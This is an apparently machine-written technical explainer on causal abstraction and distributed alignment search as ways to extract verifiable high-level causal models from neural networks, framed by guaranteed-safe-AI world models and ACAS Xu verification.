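# Causal abstraction and the extraction of verifiable high-level models from neural networks

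## What is a world model for, and why extract one from a trained network?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small model of causes and effects correctly describes a larger, messier system. In AI research, the larger system is usually a neural network. A researcher proposes a short, readable account of what the network computes, changes some internal values while the network runs, and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts. The theory is relevant to AI safety because several safety proposals need a trustworthy model of the world to check an AI system against. In many settings where AI systems work, nobody knows how to write such a model, but there is some reason to think capable networks already contain one.

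A world model predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds the term also used more loosely for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. The idea is fairly old. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces it to a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller had a separate module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

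A world model gives $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each possible next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ of the environment and an action $a$. It differs from a policy, which picks the actions by giving a probability for each one based on the task and what the agent has seen so far. A world model can be useful without being complete. For example, a model of the atmosphere that leaves out birds can still be good for forecasting rain.

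### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use world models for a more demanding purpose. They want a quantitative guarantee of safety, because testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. They build the guarantee from three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the given world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

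In the formal version, the world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because sometimes nobody can defend a single distribution, as with human behaviour. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of policy $\pi$ and world model $m$, and the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. Any certificate therefore applies to a policy paired with a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

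Without a world model, one can only verify statements about an AI system's inputs and outputs, but harm happens downstream of outputs. For example, ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to carry on. An early prototype stored this advice in a huge table, which engineers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Researchers have put a lot of work into proving properties of those networks, such as the property that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Stating and proving this property requires only the network.

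Passengers and regulators care that two aircraft at the same altitude never come within 500 feet of each other. The network doesn't output this distance, which depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn and on what the network advises a second later from the new positions. The property therefore can't be specified without equations of flight. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, supplied these equations under assumptions favorable to the networks: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that only flies straight. They then worked backwards from the unsafe states in one-second steps and found cases where the original networks let the aircraft collide.

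Flight on these terms takes a few lines of trigonometry. What a camera sees on a street does not, and there a learned model can help. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, wanted to verify that a car under neural control stops short of a stationary obstacle. Two equations cover the car's motion. For the camera, they trained a small network to draw the view at each distance under a range of physical conditions such as lighting. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. On the colour version of the problem their procedure verified 4,677 cells, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 open after 550 GPU-hours. (Most of the failures are probably not the controller's fault. By the benchmark's own constants a car at 30 metres per second needs some 57 metres to stop under full braking,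 and the grid includes starts much closer than that.)

The verified cells are safe for every image that the trained renderer can produce, but Akinwande and colleagues note that no formal guarantee connects the renderer to a real camera. They instead measured how closely the renderer's images resemble simulated camera frames.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would grant if it worked.

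- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, for instance from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly produced with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the domain have fully audited.
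- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, meaning that their predicted possibilities include everything the physics allows.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

If someone extracts a causal model from a trained network and experts audit all of it, the result seems to fit the wording of level 3, which lets machine learning help produce the model and sets no condition on how. The same network, used as a simulator without anyone looking inside, would be level 1. Moving from level 1 to level 3 is much of the appeal of extraction. But at level 3 the experts audit a causal model of the environment, which is different from a causal model of how a network arrives at its answers, even if the two share variable names.

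### Ways of building one

Engineers can write a world model by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators. Dalrymple and colleagues think this gives the best understanding of the model's assumptions, and they rate such models at level 4 or 5. But they doubt that handwritten models can be accurate enough for systems that deal with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

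For those cases, they discuss several kinds of automation. Language models could write probabilistic programs, which are code that states a model together with its uncertainties. People can read such code, and the main worry is whether it predicts well. A system could also use Bayesian learning, keeping many theories and weighting each by how well it accounts for the evidence, so that its predictions are explicitly uncertain where the theories disagree. The exact calculation is usually infeasible, so this depends on good approximations. The most ambitious plan is to prove that a model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which would take an immense amount of computation.

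Dalrymple and colleagues do not include extraction from a trained network among these routes, but they do discuss extracting things other than a world model. In their discussion of verifiers, they suggest distilling the algorithms that a network has learned into ordinary code, which existing tools can verify. They also consider extracting a readable policy from a black box and proving it safe directly. They don't count this as guaranteed safe AI, because it uses no world model separate from the policy. They suspect it may also be harder, because the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. If they are right about chess, that seems like a reason to search a network for the rules rather than the strategy, though the paper does not propose this.

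Dalrymple's own programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, has also chosen to write models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had improved faster than the programme's designers expected, so the programme gave up developing specialised AI systems and broadened its mathematical toolkit. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann described tools that people and AI agents would use to write world models together, with cybersecurity as the first application.

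### The case for extraction

People can read a hand-written model and dispute its assumptions, but they cannot write one for most complicated domains. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems already solve prediction problems in domains that people cannot yet model. Nobody can tell from the weights how these systems do it. Extracting a world model from such a network promises the network's accuracy in a form that an expert could check.

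Richens and colleagues also proved that, for a certain class of agents, there is something to extract. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to it, and pursues goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals. It need not be perfect. It only has to succeed with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the probability that the best possible agent would. Under those conditions the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

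$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. A competent agent pursues whichever alternative is more likely to succeed, so each choice is evidence about the odds, and enough choices give an estimate of the transition probabilities. For a transition with even odds and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.05 when $n$ is 201. Richens and colleagues also showed that an agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment.

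This is encouraging for extraction, but an auditor would want more. The output is a table of probabilities over states that the questioner can already name. It doesn't explain how the network works, and Richens and colleagues note that their theorem does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan.

The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes a much bolder plan, in which researchers interpret the world model inside an advanced AI system, discard everything else, and train or write a new policy on top of it. The plan relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that efficient concepts are largely a feature of the world, so that different minds converge on the same ones and people would recognise those in a network. The essay also reports evidence against its view. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the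 model talked about the Tower accordingly but did not bring up the Tower when talking about Rome. A single, separable store of facts should not behave this way. The essay's answer, which may be right but is still a hope, is that today's systems either have a unified world model that nobody has properly seen or will form one once they are more capable.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that build a formally analysable abstraction alongside their predictive model as they learn. If this worked, new systems would not need extraction, but it would not help with existing networks.

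### Causal models, and networks as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables. Some of them, the inputs, get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has a stated rule for computing it from other variables. One can intervene on the model by fixing a variable's value.

A crude model of a road has three yes-or-no variables: fog, fog lamps and collisions. Fog is set outside the model. When there is fog, drivers switch their lamps on and cars collide. Lamps and collisions are perfectly correlated in the records, so a system trained on them could correctly predict collisions from lamps. An intervention that fixes the lamps to "on" whatever the weather overrides the rule for lamps and leaves every other rule in place. Fog and collisions do not change, because neither depends on the lamps. A model that had learned only the correlation would wrongly predict collisions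 on clear days.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the same point about safety assurance. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but an engineer often needs to know how worse visibility would affect safety.

A neural network is literally a causal model too. Its variables are its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and a fixed rule computes each one from earlier ones. Each of the collision-avoidance networks has six layers of 50 neurons, or 300 such variables. Anyone who has the weights can intervene on a variable by stopping the computation midway, overwriting a number, and letting the rest run. Unlike with roads, an experimenter can repeat exactly the same run with one thing changed, as often as computing resources permit.

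The trained network is the low-level model. A high-level model is a small, readable causal model that someone proposes as a description of what the network computes. For a collision-avoidance network, it might have three variables: whether the other aircraft is closing, which side it is on, and which way to turn. Causal abstraction defines when such a description is correct.

### Environment, representation and description

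The word "model" makes it easy to confuse three things. In collision avoidance, the environment is two aircraft, with their positions, speeds and laws of motion. The network's internal representation of the environment is a pattern in the 300 activations from which one could read, say, how fast the gap is closing. The high-level model is the researcher's diagram, in which "closing" and "side" determine "turn".

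Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner to distinguish the real living room, the state of the control network that receives the camera's pictures, and a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. On their definition, the network contains a world model if some simple function of its state gives the same position on the plan as simplifying the real room would. Accuracy on the task is not enough to show that a network has a world model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues see little use in calling that a model of the game. Their definition covers only the current state of the world, not the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy it without giving a verifier any information about what happens next.

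A network may represent the closing speed without using it, or may represent it wrongly. If the network advises a wrong turn in some situation, a perfect high-level model of its computation will include that error. The model might also contain no laws of flight, because the network's task is to give advice, and it can do that without computing where the aircraft goes.

The question is whether anyone can find a high-level model that faithfully describes what a trained network computes, and whether a verifier could use the extracted model as the world model for checking safety claims. A safety claim requires the high-level model to match the network and the network to match its environment. Interventions inside the network can by themselves test only the first match.

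## When does a simple causal model describe what a network computes?

A high-level model can fail because one of its variables combines things that have different effects. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of total blood cholesterol, which doctors once thought was an important cause of heart disease. Dietary experiments disagreed about whether raising it did harm or good. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease, and one diet can raise LDL while another raises HDL by the same amount. Raising total cholesterol is therefore not one intervention with one effect, and no rule that computes heart disease from the total alone can be right about both diets.

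A high-level model of a neural network can go wrong in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition, called exact transformation, that rules this out.

### Exact transformation

The condition uses two translations. The first, $\tau$, takes a complete state of the low-level model and returns a state of the high-level model, much as a thermometer turns the motions of many molecules into one temperature. The other, $\omega$, takes an intervention on the low-level model and returns the high-level intervention that it amounts to. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the low-level model under intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ for the values that all the variables then take. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact transformation of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

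$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention and run the high-level model instead. The two results must be the same. This version of the equation comes from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which adapted the theory to neural networks. The original equation compares probability distributions because it also covers systems that involve chance.

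The translation of interventions must also satisfy two conditions. First, every high-level intervention needs at least one low-level counterpart, or the high-level model would contain claims that nobody could test. Second, if one low-level intervention adds to another, its translation must add to the other's translation. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example that violates the second condition, in which leaving the low-level system alone counts as an intervention in the high-level model.

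If the equation holds, a verifier can use the high-level model alone to work out how an allowed intervention affects the high-level variables. Whether it holds depends on which interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a vote with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where members of a group respond alike to two advertisements. A high-level model that keeps only the three group totals and the winner is exact if the campaign can intervene only on the advertisements. If someone could also fix the vote of voter 3, that intervention would have no obvious high-level counterpart, because fixing one vote does not fix a group's total.

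Beckers and Halpern also show that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. In one model, a variable $X_1$ determines $X_2$, and the only allowed interventions set $X_1$. In another, the two variables are unrelated, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other, even though only the first contains a causal link. This happens because whoever compares the models can choose $\omega$ freely, and so can match "set $X_1$" with "set both".

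Beckers and Halpern fix this by letting $\tau$ determine $\omega$. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level intervention only if $\tau$ maps the set of states that the low-level intervention leaves possible to exactly the set that the high-level intervention leaves possible. They call the result a strong abstraction if, in addition, every possible intervention on the high-level model has a low-level counterpart.

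### Constructive abstraction

Even a strong abstraction could mix the network's variables in a way that reveals little about where the network computes each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own part of the network. An alignment divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, with one group $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. For each $X$, a rule $\pi_X$ determines the value of $X$ from the values in $\Pi_X$. Together these rules make up $\tau$, which determines $\omega$. If the equation above holds for this $\tau$ and $\omega$, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

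*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and especially useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since given examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so constructiveness is a stricter requirement.

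Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment consists of dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish. They illustrate this with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its three hidden neurons hold $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and the output is half their sum. Dropping the third neuron, merging the other two, and keeping only which number is larger leaves a readable model in which a yes-or-no variable records whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, and the output is $x_1$ if yes and $x_2$ if no.

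That model gives the right output for every input, but it fails if one intervenes in the middle. Run the network on 3 and 1, and fix the first two neurons at 7 and 0, the values they take on the inputs 9 and 2. The yes-or-no variable is still "yes", so the high-level model predicts 3. The network outputs half of $7 + 0 + 4$, which is 5.5. Those neurons carry the size of the gap as well as its direction, and the output depends on the size. A high-level variable that holds the gap $|x_1 - x_2|$ would pass. (Geiger and colleagues present the yes-or-no version as a constructive abstraction. By this arithmetic, that is right only if one intervenes on nothing but the inputs.)

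### Variables spread across neurons

Sensible high-level variables sometimes depend on the same low-level variable. Beckers and Halpern describe an object at a low level by its mass, velocity and height, and at a high level by its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so the three low-level variables cannot be divided into separate groups that each determine one energy.

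This problem is worse in neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) points out that, according to much interpretability research, information about a concept does not line up with single neurons, and one neuron often serves several concepts. Requiring a separate group of neurons for each high-level variable may therefore be too strict.

Geiger and colleagues solve this by applying an invertible function to the activations and dividing up the new coordinates instead of the neurons. Sutter and colleagues call this function the alignment map. Because it is invertible, it loses no information, and an experimenter can convert the activations to the new coordinates, overwrite one of them, convert back and let the network continue.

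An example from *Causal Abstraction* shows why this helps. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The neurons hold about (1.28, 0.60) for the inputs (1, 1) and about (0.34, 0.94) for (0, 1).

Suppose an experimenter wants to change the first input's value from 1 to 0 inside the network. If they copy only the first neuron's value from the second case, the neurons hold (0.34, 0.60). Undoing the rotation gives about (0.12, 0.68), which matches no real pair of inputs, because the second neuron still holds part of the old first input. If the experimenter undoes the rotation first, the coordinates are (1, 1). They can then change the first to 0 and rotate again to get (0.34, 0.94), as intended. The rotation is known here because someone wrote it into the network, but in a trained network researchers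 have to learn it.

### Interchange interventions

To test an alignment, we need to know which high-level value a set of activations represents. We can't tell by inspecting a vector of 768 numbers that it means "the first two numbers add up to 11", so an interchange intervention takes the vector from a run in which the high-level value is known.

The experimenter picks a base input and a source input. They run the network on the source and record the activations in the group $\Pi_X$. Then they run it on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded values, and let the rest of the computation proceed. They also run the high-level model on the base, with $X$ set to the value it has on the source. If the high-level model is right, the two outputs agree. When a variable is spread across neurons, the experimenter copies coordinates under the alignment map.

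In the formal theory, Geiger and colleagues define $\pi_X$ by running both models on the same input. The activations the network produces in $\Pi_X$ then stand for the value that $X$ takes on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations but different values of $X$, the abstraction fails for that alignment. The map $\pi_X$ is undefined for activations that no input produces. Other methods, described in an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab, overwrite activations with zeros or with randomly disturbed values. This can show that a location matters, but the theory assigns no high-level value to those numbers, so it doesn't predict what should happen.

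The test therefore doesn't cover every value a neuron could take. If a neuron holds the sum of two single digits, interchange interventions can set it to any whole number from 0 to 18, but never to 11.5 or 40. The network could do anything with those values and still pass the test. No permitted input produces them, but if the network later receives the number 25, the neuron could take a value above 18, where the network's behavior is untested.

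When a task is small enough, researchers can try every interchange. Geiger and colleagues use a task with four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon. The correct output is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For each pair, the high-level model has one intermediate variable that records whether the shapes match.

If the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is "false". Copying the first pair's variable from a source that starts with a square and a triangle means that neither pair counts as a match, so the output should change to "true". The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 combinations for replacing both variables from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues wrote a network for this task by hand and checked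 with a program that the equation holds for all of these combinations.

Most trained networks will not pass every time, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchanges after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For one variable $X$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{(b,s)}\left[\,\mathcal{L}(b;\ \Pi_X \leftarrow s) = \mathcal{H}(b;\ X \leftarrow s)\,\right]$$

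where $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and the arrow means "takes its value from". If base and source are always the same input, nothing changes inside the network and IIA is just the ordinary rate of agreement between the two models' outputs. With different sources it is more demanding. The Stanford AI Lab explainer notes that a network can have perfect accuracy on its task and imperfect IIA. Such a network gets the right answers by some other route than the one in the high-level model.

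### A worked example

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, $X + Y + Z$. According to hypothesis A, it first computes $X + Y$, stores the result, and then adds $Z$. According to hypothesis B, it first computes and stores $Y + Z$, and then adds $X$. Both hypotheses predict the correct sum for every input, so checking the network's outputs cannot tell them apart.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), the source input is (7, 4, 5), and we copy the contents of the suspected location from source to base. If the location holds $X + Y$, it now contains $7 + 4 = 11$, and the network adds the base's 3 and outputs 14. If it holds $Y + Z$, it now contains $4 + 5 = 9$, and the network adds the base's 1 and outputs 10. One run is enough to reject at least one of the hypotheses about that location.

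With (4, 5, 6) as the source, hypothesis A predicts $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$ and hypothesis B predicts $1 + 5 + 6 = 12$, so an output of 12 would not show which hypothesis is right. The table adds two other possibilities for comparison.

| What the location holds | Output with source (7, 4, 5) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| $X + Y$ (hypothesis A) | 14 | 12 |
| $Y + Z$ (hypothesis B) | 10 | 12 |
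| $X + Y + Z$ | 16 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the uninformative pair to explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. This does no harm, because they require agreement on all pairs of inputs before accepting a hypothesis. The Stanford explainer keeps the source (4, 5, 6) but starts from (1, 3, 5). Hypothesis A then predicts 14 and hypothesis B predicts 12, so that pair separates them.

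If the base is $(x, y, z)$ and the source is $(x', y', z')$, hypothesis A predicts $x' + y' + z$ and hypothesis B predicts $x + y' + z'$. These predictions are equal exactly when $x' - x = z' - z$, meaning that the first and third numbers change by the same amount from base to source. If the experimenter draws every number at random from the digits 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7 per cent of pairs. So if the location holds $X + Y$, hypothesis A gets an IIA of 100 per cent and hypothesis B gets about 7 per cent.

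But suppose the test inputs are all runs of consecutive numbers, such as (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 4). Between any two of these inputs, the first and third numbers change by the same amount. Hypothesis B now also scores 100 per cent, at a location that does not hold $Y + Z$, and adding more inputs of the same kind would not lower its score.

Some pairs are even less informative. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 1, 9), the first two numbers sum to 3 in both, so hypothesis A predicts that the output stays at 6. A location that has no effect on the output would pass this test. If many of the test pairs are like this, almost any location will have a high IIA.

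An IIA therefore depends on the network, the high-level model, the alignment and the set of test pairs. Changing the pairs can raise it from 7 to 100, as it does here. This is a problem for safety claims, because the situations that matter most may be rare, and pairs drawn from ordinary inputs will seldom include them.

### Why a probe is not enough

An easier way to look for $X + Y$ in a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a value from the activations at some location. If the probe predicts $X + Y$ accurately, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

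In 2021, Geiger and colleagues constructed a network that shows the difference between the values a network encodes and the values it uses. The network adds three numbers using three hidden neurons, which hold $X + Y$, $X + Y + Z$ and $Z$. The output copies the second neuron and does not depend on the other two. A probe would recover $X + Y$ perfectly from the first neuron and $Z$ from the third, so someone relying on probes could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

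An interchange intervention contradicts hypothesis A. If we copy the first neuron's value from a run on (7, 4, 5) into a run on (1, 2, 3), hypothesis A predicts an output of 14, but the output stays at 6. The first neuron holds the sum of the first two inputs, as hypothesis A claims, but it has no effect on the output.

Even if a probe finds an accurate closing speed in a collision-avoidance network, the network may base its advice on a cruder estimate elsewhere, so the probe result alone should not reassure an engineer.

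### The first trained networks

The same 2021 paper applied the method to trained language models, though these were tiny by current standards. Geiger, Richardson and Potts had used an early form of interchange interventions on language models in 2020, but the 2021 study was the first to use the formal theory of constructive abstraction in this way. Later work still follows a recognisable version of its procedure, in which researchers propose a high-level model, search for an alignment and then test it with interchange interventions.

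The task was natural language inference, in which a network must classify one sentence as implying a second, contradicting it or doing neither. Geiger and colleagues used artificial sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not", for example about whether every baker eats no bread. The high-level model came from the program that had labelled these examples. The program compared matching phrases in the two sentences, starting with single words and combining the results up a tree. One of the model's variables represents whether the two object noun phrases mean the same thing, one is more specific than the other, or neither.

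They trained two networks. One was based on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and it got 88.5 per cent of the test examples right. The other, a recurrent network trained from scratch, got 46 per cent. Did BERT do better because it had learned something like the tree?

Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and, for each variable and each candidate location, tried all one million ordered pairs of base and source. Because they didn't expect perfect agreement, they looked for the largest set of examples within which every interchange, in both directions, gave the predicted output. The abstraction holds exactly within such a set. They also required that at least one interchange in the set change the output, so that a location with no effect could not pass.

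For almost every variable in the tree, the researchers found a set of significant size in BERT. The sets in the recurrent network were much smaller. For the relation between the object noun phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. Probes detected information about this relation at nearly every location the researchers examined, but interchange interventions identified only a few where it affected the answer in the right way.

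This is decent evidence that BERT computed some of the same intermediate results as the program, but weaker evidence that it ran the program. Geiger and colleagues chose each set of examples because the abstraction held on it, so perfect agreement within a set is expected. The informative results are how large the sets are and how much they differ between the networks. They also tested a separate high-level model for each variable, with all the other intermediate variables removed. A network could pass many of these tests one at a time, on different examples, without combining the results as the full tree does.

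## How does distributed alignment search find the match?

Interchange interventions test an alignment, but someone has to propose it first. In a small network, one could try groups of neurons until one passes the test, but this often fails because there is little reason for each variable to have its own neurons. The next layer takes weighted sums of the neurons, so it can extract a quantity encoded along a direction that combines all the neurons about as easily as one encoded in a single neuron.

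Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses data to learn the kind of rotation that the experimenter already knew in the 20-degree example. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

### Copying a direction instead of a neuron

Let $h$ be the list of activations at one place in the network. DAS uses a matrix $R$ with $k$ orthonormal rows: each row is a direction in the space of activations, has length one, and is at right angles to the other rows. Multiplying $h$ by $R$ gives $k$ numbers, which are the positions of $h$ along those directions. The intervention replaces the base activations with

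$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top (R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}})$$

The bracket is the difference between source and base along the $k$ directions, and $R^\top$ converts it back into changes to the neurons. The result matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along every direction perpendicular to them. The hypothesis is that the subspace spanned by the $k$ directions carries the high-level variable.

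Suppose two neurons encode a variable as the sum of their activations. Their activations are (3, 1) on the base input, with sum 4, and (1, 5) on the source input, with sum 6. Let $R$ have the single row $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $R\,h_{\text{base}}$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$ and $R\,h_{\text{source}}$ is $6/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying their difference, $2/\sqrt{2}$, by $R^\top$ gives (1, 1). Adding this to the base activations gives (4, 2), which has the source's sum, 6, and keeps the base's difference between the two neurons, 2.

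Copying only the first neuron gives (1, 1), with sum 2, and copying only the second gives (3, 5), with sum 8. Neither sum matches the base's or the source's. Copying both gives the source's sum, but it also replaces the difference, which may encode another variable.

One pair of inputs is not enough to find the direction. Swapping along $(-1,2)/\sqrt{5}$ turns (3, 1) into (1, 5), the entire source state, so it also gives a sum of 6. A different source, (2, 2), shows that this direction is wrong, because the sum should stay at 4 but the swap gives (2.4, 2.2), with sum 4.6. Swapping along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ correctly leaves the neurons at (3, 1).

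### What training changes

The aim is to find the $R$ with the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA is awkward to maximise directly, because turning $R$ slightly usually changes none of the network's answers and so gives gradient descent nothing to work with. Geiger and colleagues minimise a cross-entropy loss instead:

$$\text{loss}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(\mathcal{H}(b;\ X \leftarrow s)\big)$$

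Here $p_R$ is the probability that the network assigns, after the swap along $R$, to the output that the high-level model predicts. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if this probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

Each step of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a base and a source, and take the high-level model's prediction for the interchange as the label.
2. Carry out the interchange in the network, swapping along $R$.
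3. Compute the loss, trace it back through the later layers, and turn $R$ a little in the direction that lowers it, keeping the rows orthonormal.

Training changes only $R$, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. If the weights could change too, training would make the network fit the hypothesis, which an older method, interchange intervention training, does on purpose. When the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own rows of $R$. In principle, any invertible, differentiable map could replace the rotation, but flexible nonlinear maps can fit too many high-level models.

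### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the task with four shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. This time they trained a network instead of writing one by hand. Each object was a random vector, and each of the network's three layers had 16 or 32 neurons. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network was right every time, even on objects that were not in its training data.

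They compared three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. The second computes only the left relation, and the third stores only which object comes first. Both leave the rest to the final step. They trained DAS on 640,000 examples of interventions for each model.

They also tried two ways of assigning variables to neurons. A brute-force search tested every group of neighbouring neurons in each layer. The other method replaced the rotation that DAS had learned with a nearby assignment of variables to individual neurons. The table gives the best IIA in the network's first layer, in per cent. Guessing would score about 50.

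| High-level model | DAS | Nearby neuron assignment | Brute-force search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| Left relation only | 99 | 60 | 64 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 46 | 50 |

In the last row, DAS could not make the first object's identity fit, even though it had the same network and the same number of examples as in the successful cases. Geiger and colleagues then used a second rotation to search for that identity inside the subspace for the left relation, and again scored about 50. The network apparently stores whether the two objects match without storing which objects they are.

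The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. This is less of a worry than usual because the rotation has at most 1,024 entries, far too few to memorise 640,000 examples. The brute-force score is a weak benchmark because the search tried only neighbouring neurons, and the nearby assignment beat it by 13 points on the main hypothesis. The best possible assignment to neurons might do better still. Finding it would mean testing every way of choosing 16 neurons out of 32, which Geiger and colleagues estimate would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

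DAS failed on small untrained networks with random weights, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough network contains so many accidental mechanisms that DAS can find some that match the high-level model.

The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in one word. If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. For example, people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed high-level model has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether there is a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the ninth layer, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable.

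This result is weaker than the equality result, although it looks as good. When Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace aligned with the word relation, they recovered the identities of the words with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. At that point BERT was storing the two words side by side and had perhaps not yet compared them. The high-level model still passed, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them.

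(The brute-force scores printed for BERT are the same in all nine cells as those for the equality network, which is probably a copying mistake. The comparison with brute-force search therefore rests on the equality task.)

### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

The user of DAS has to choose $k$, the size of the subspace. For a layer with 1,024 dimensions one would ideally train DAS 1,024 times, once for each size. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with something gradient descent can learn. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a full rotation and also the boundaries between the coordinates that belong to each variable. During training the boundaries are soft. If a variable's coordinates lie between boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, the share of coordinate $i$ that comes from the source is

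$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

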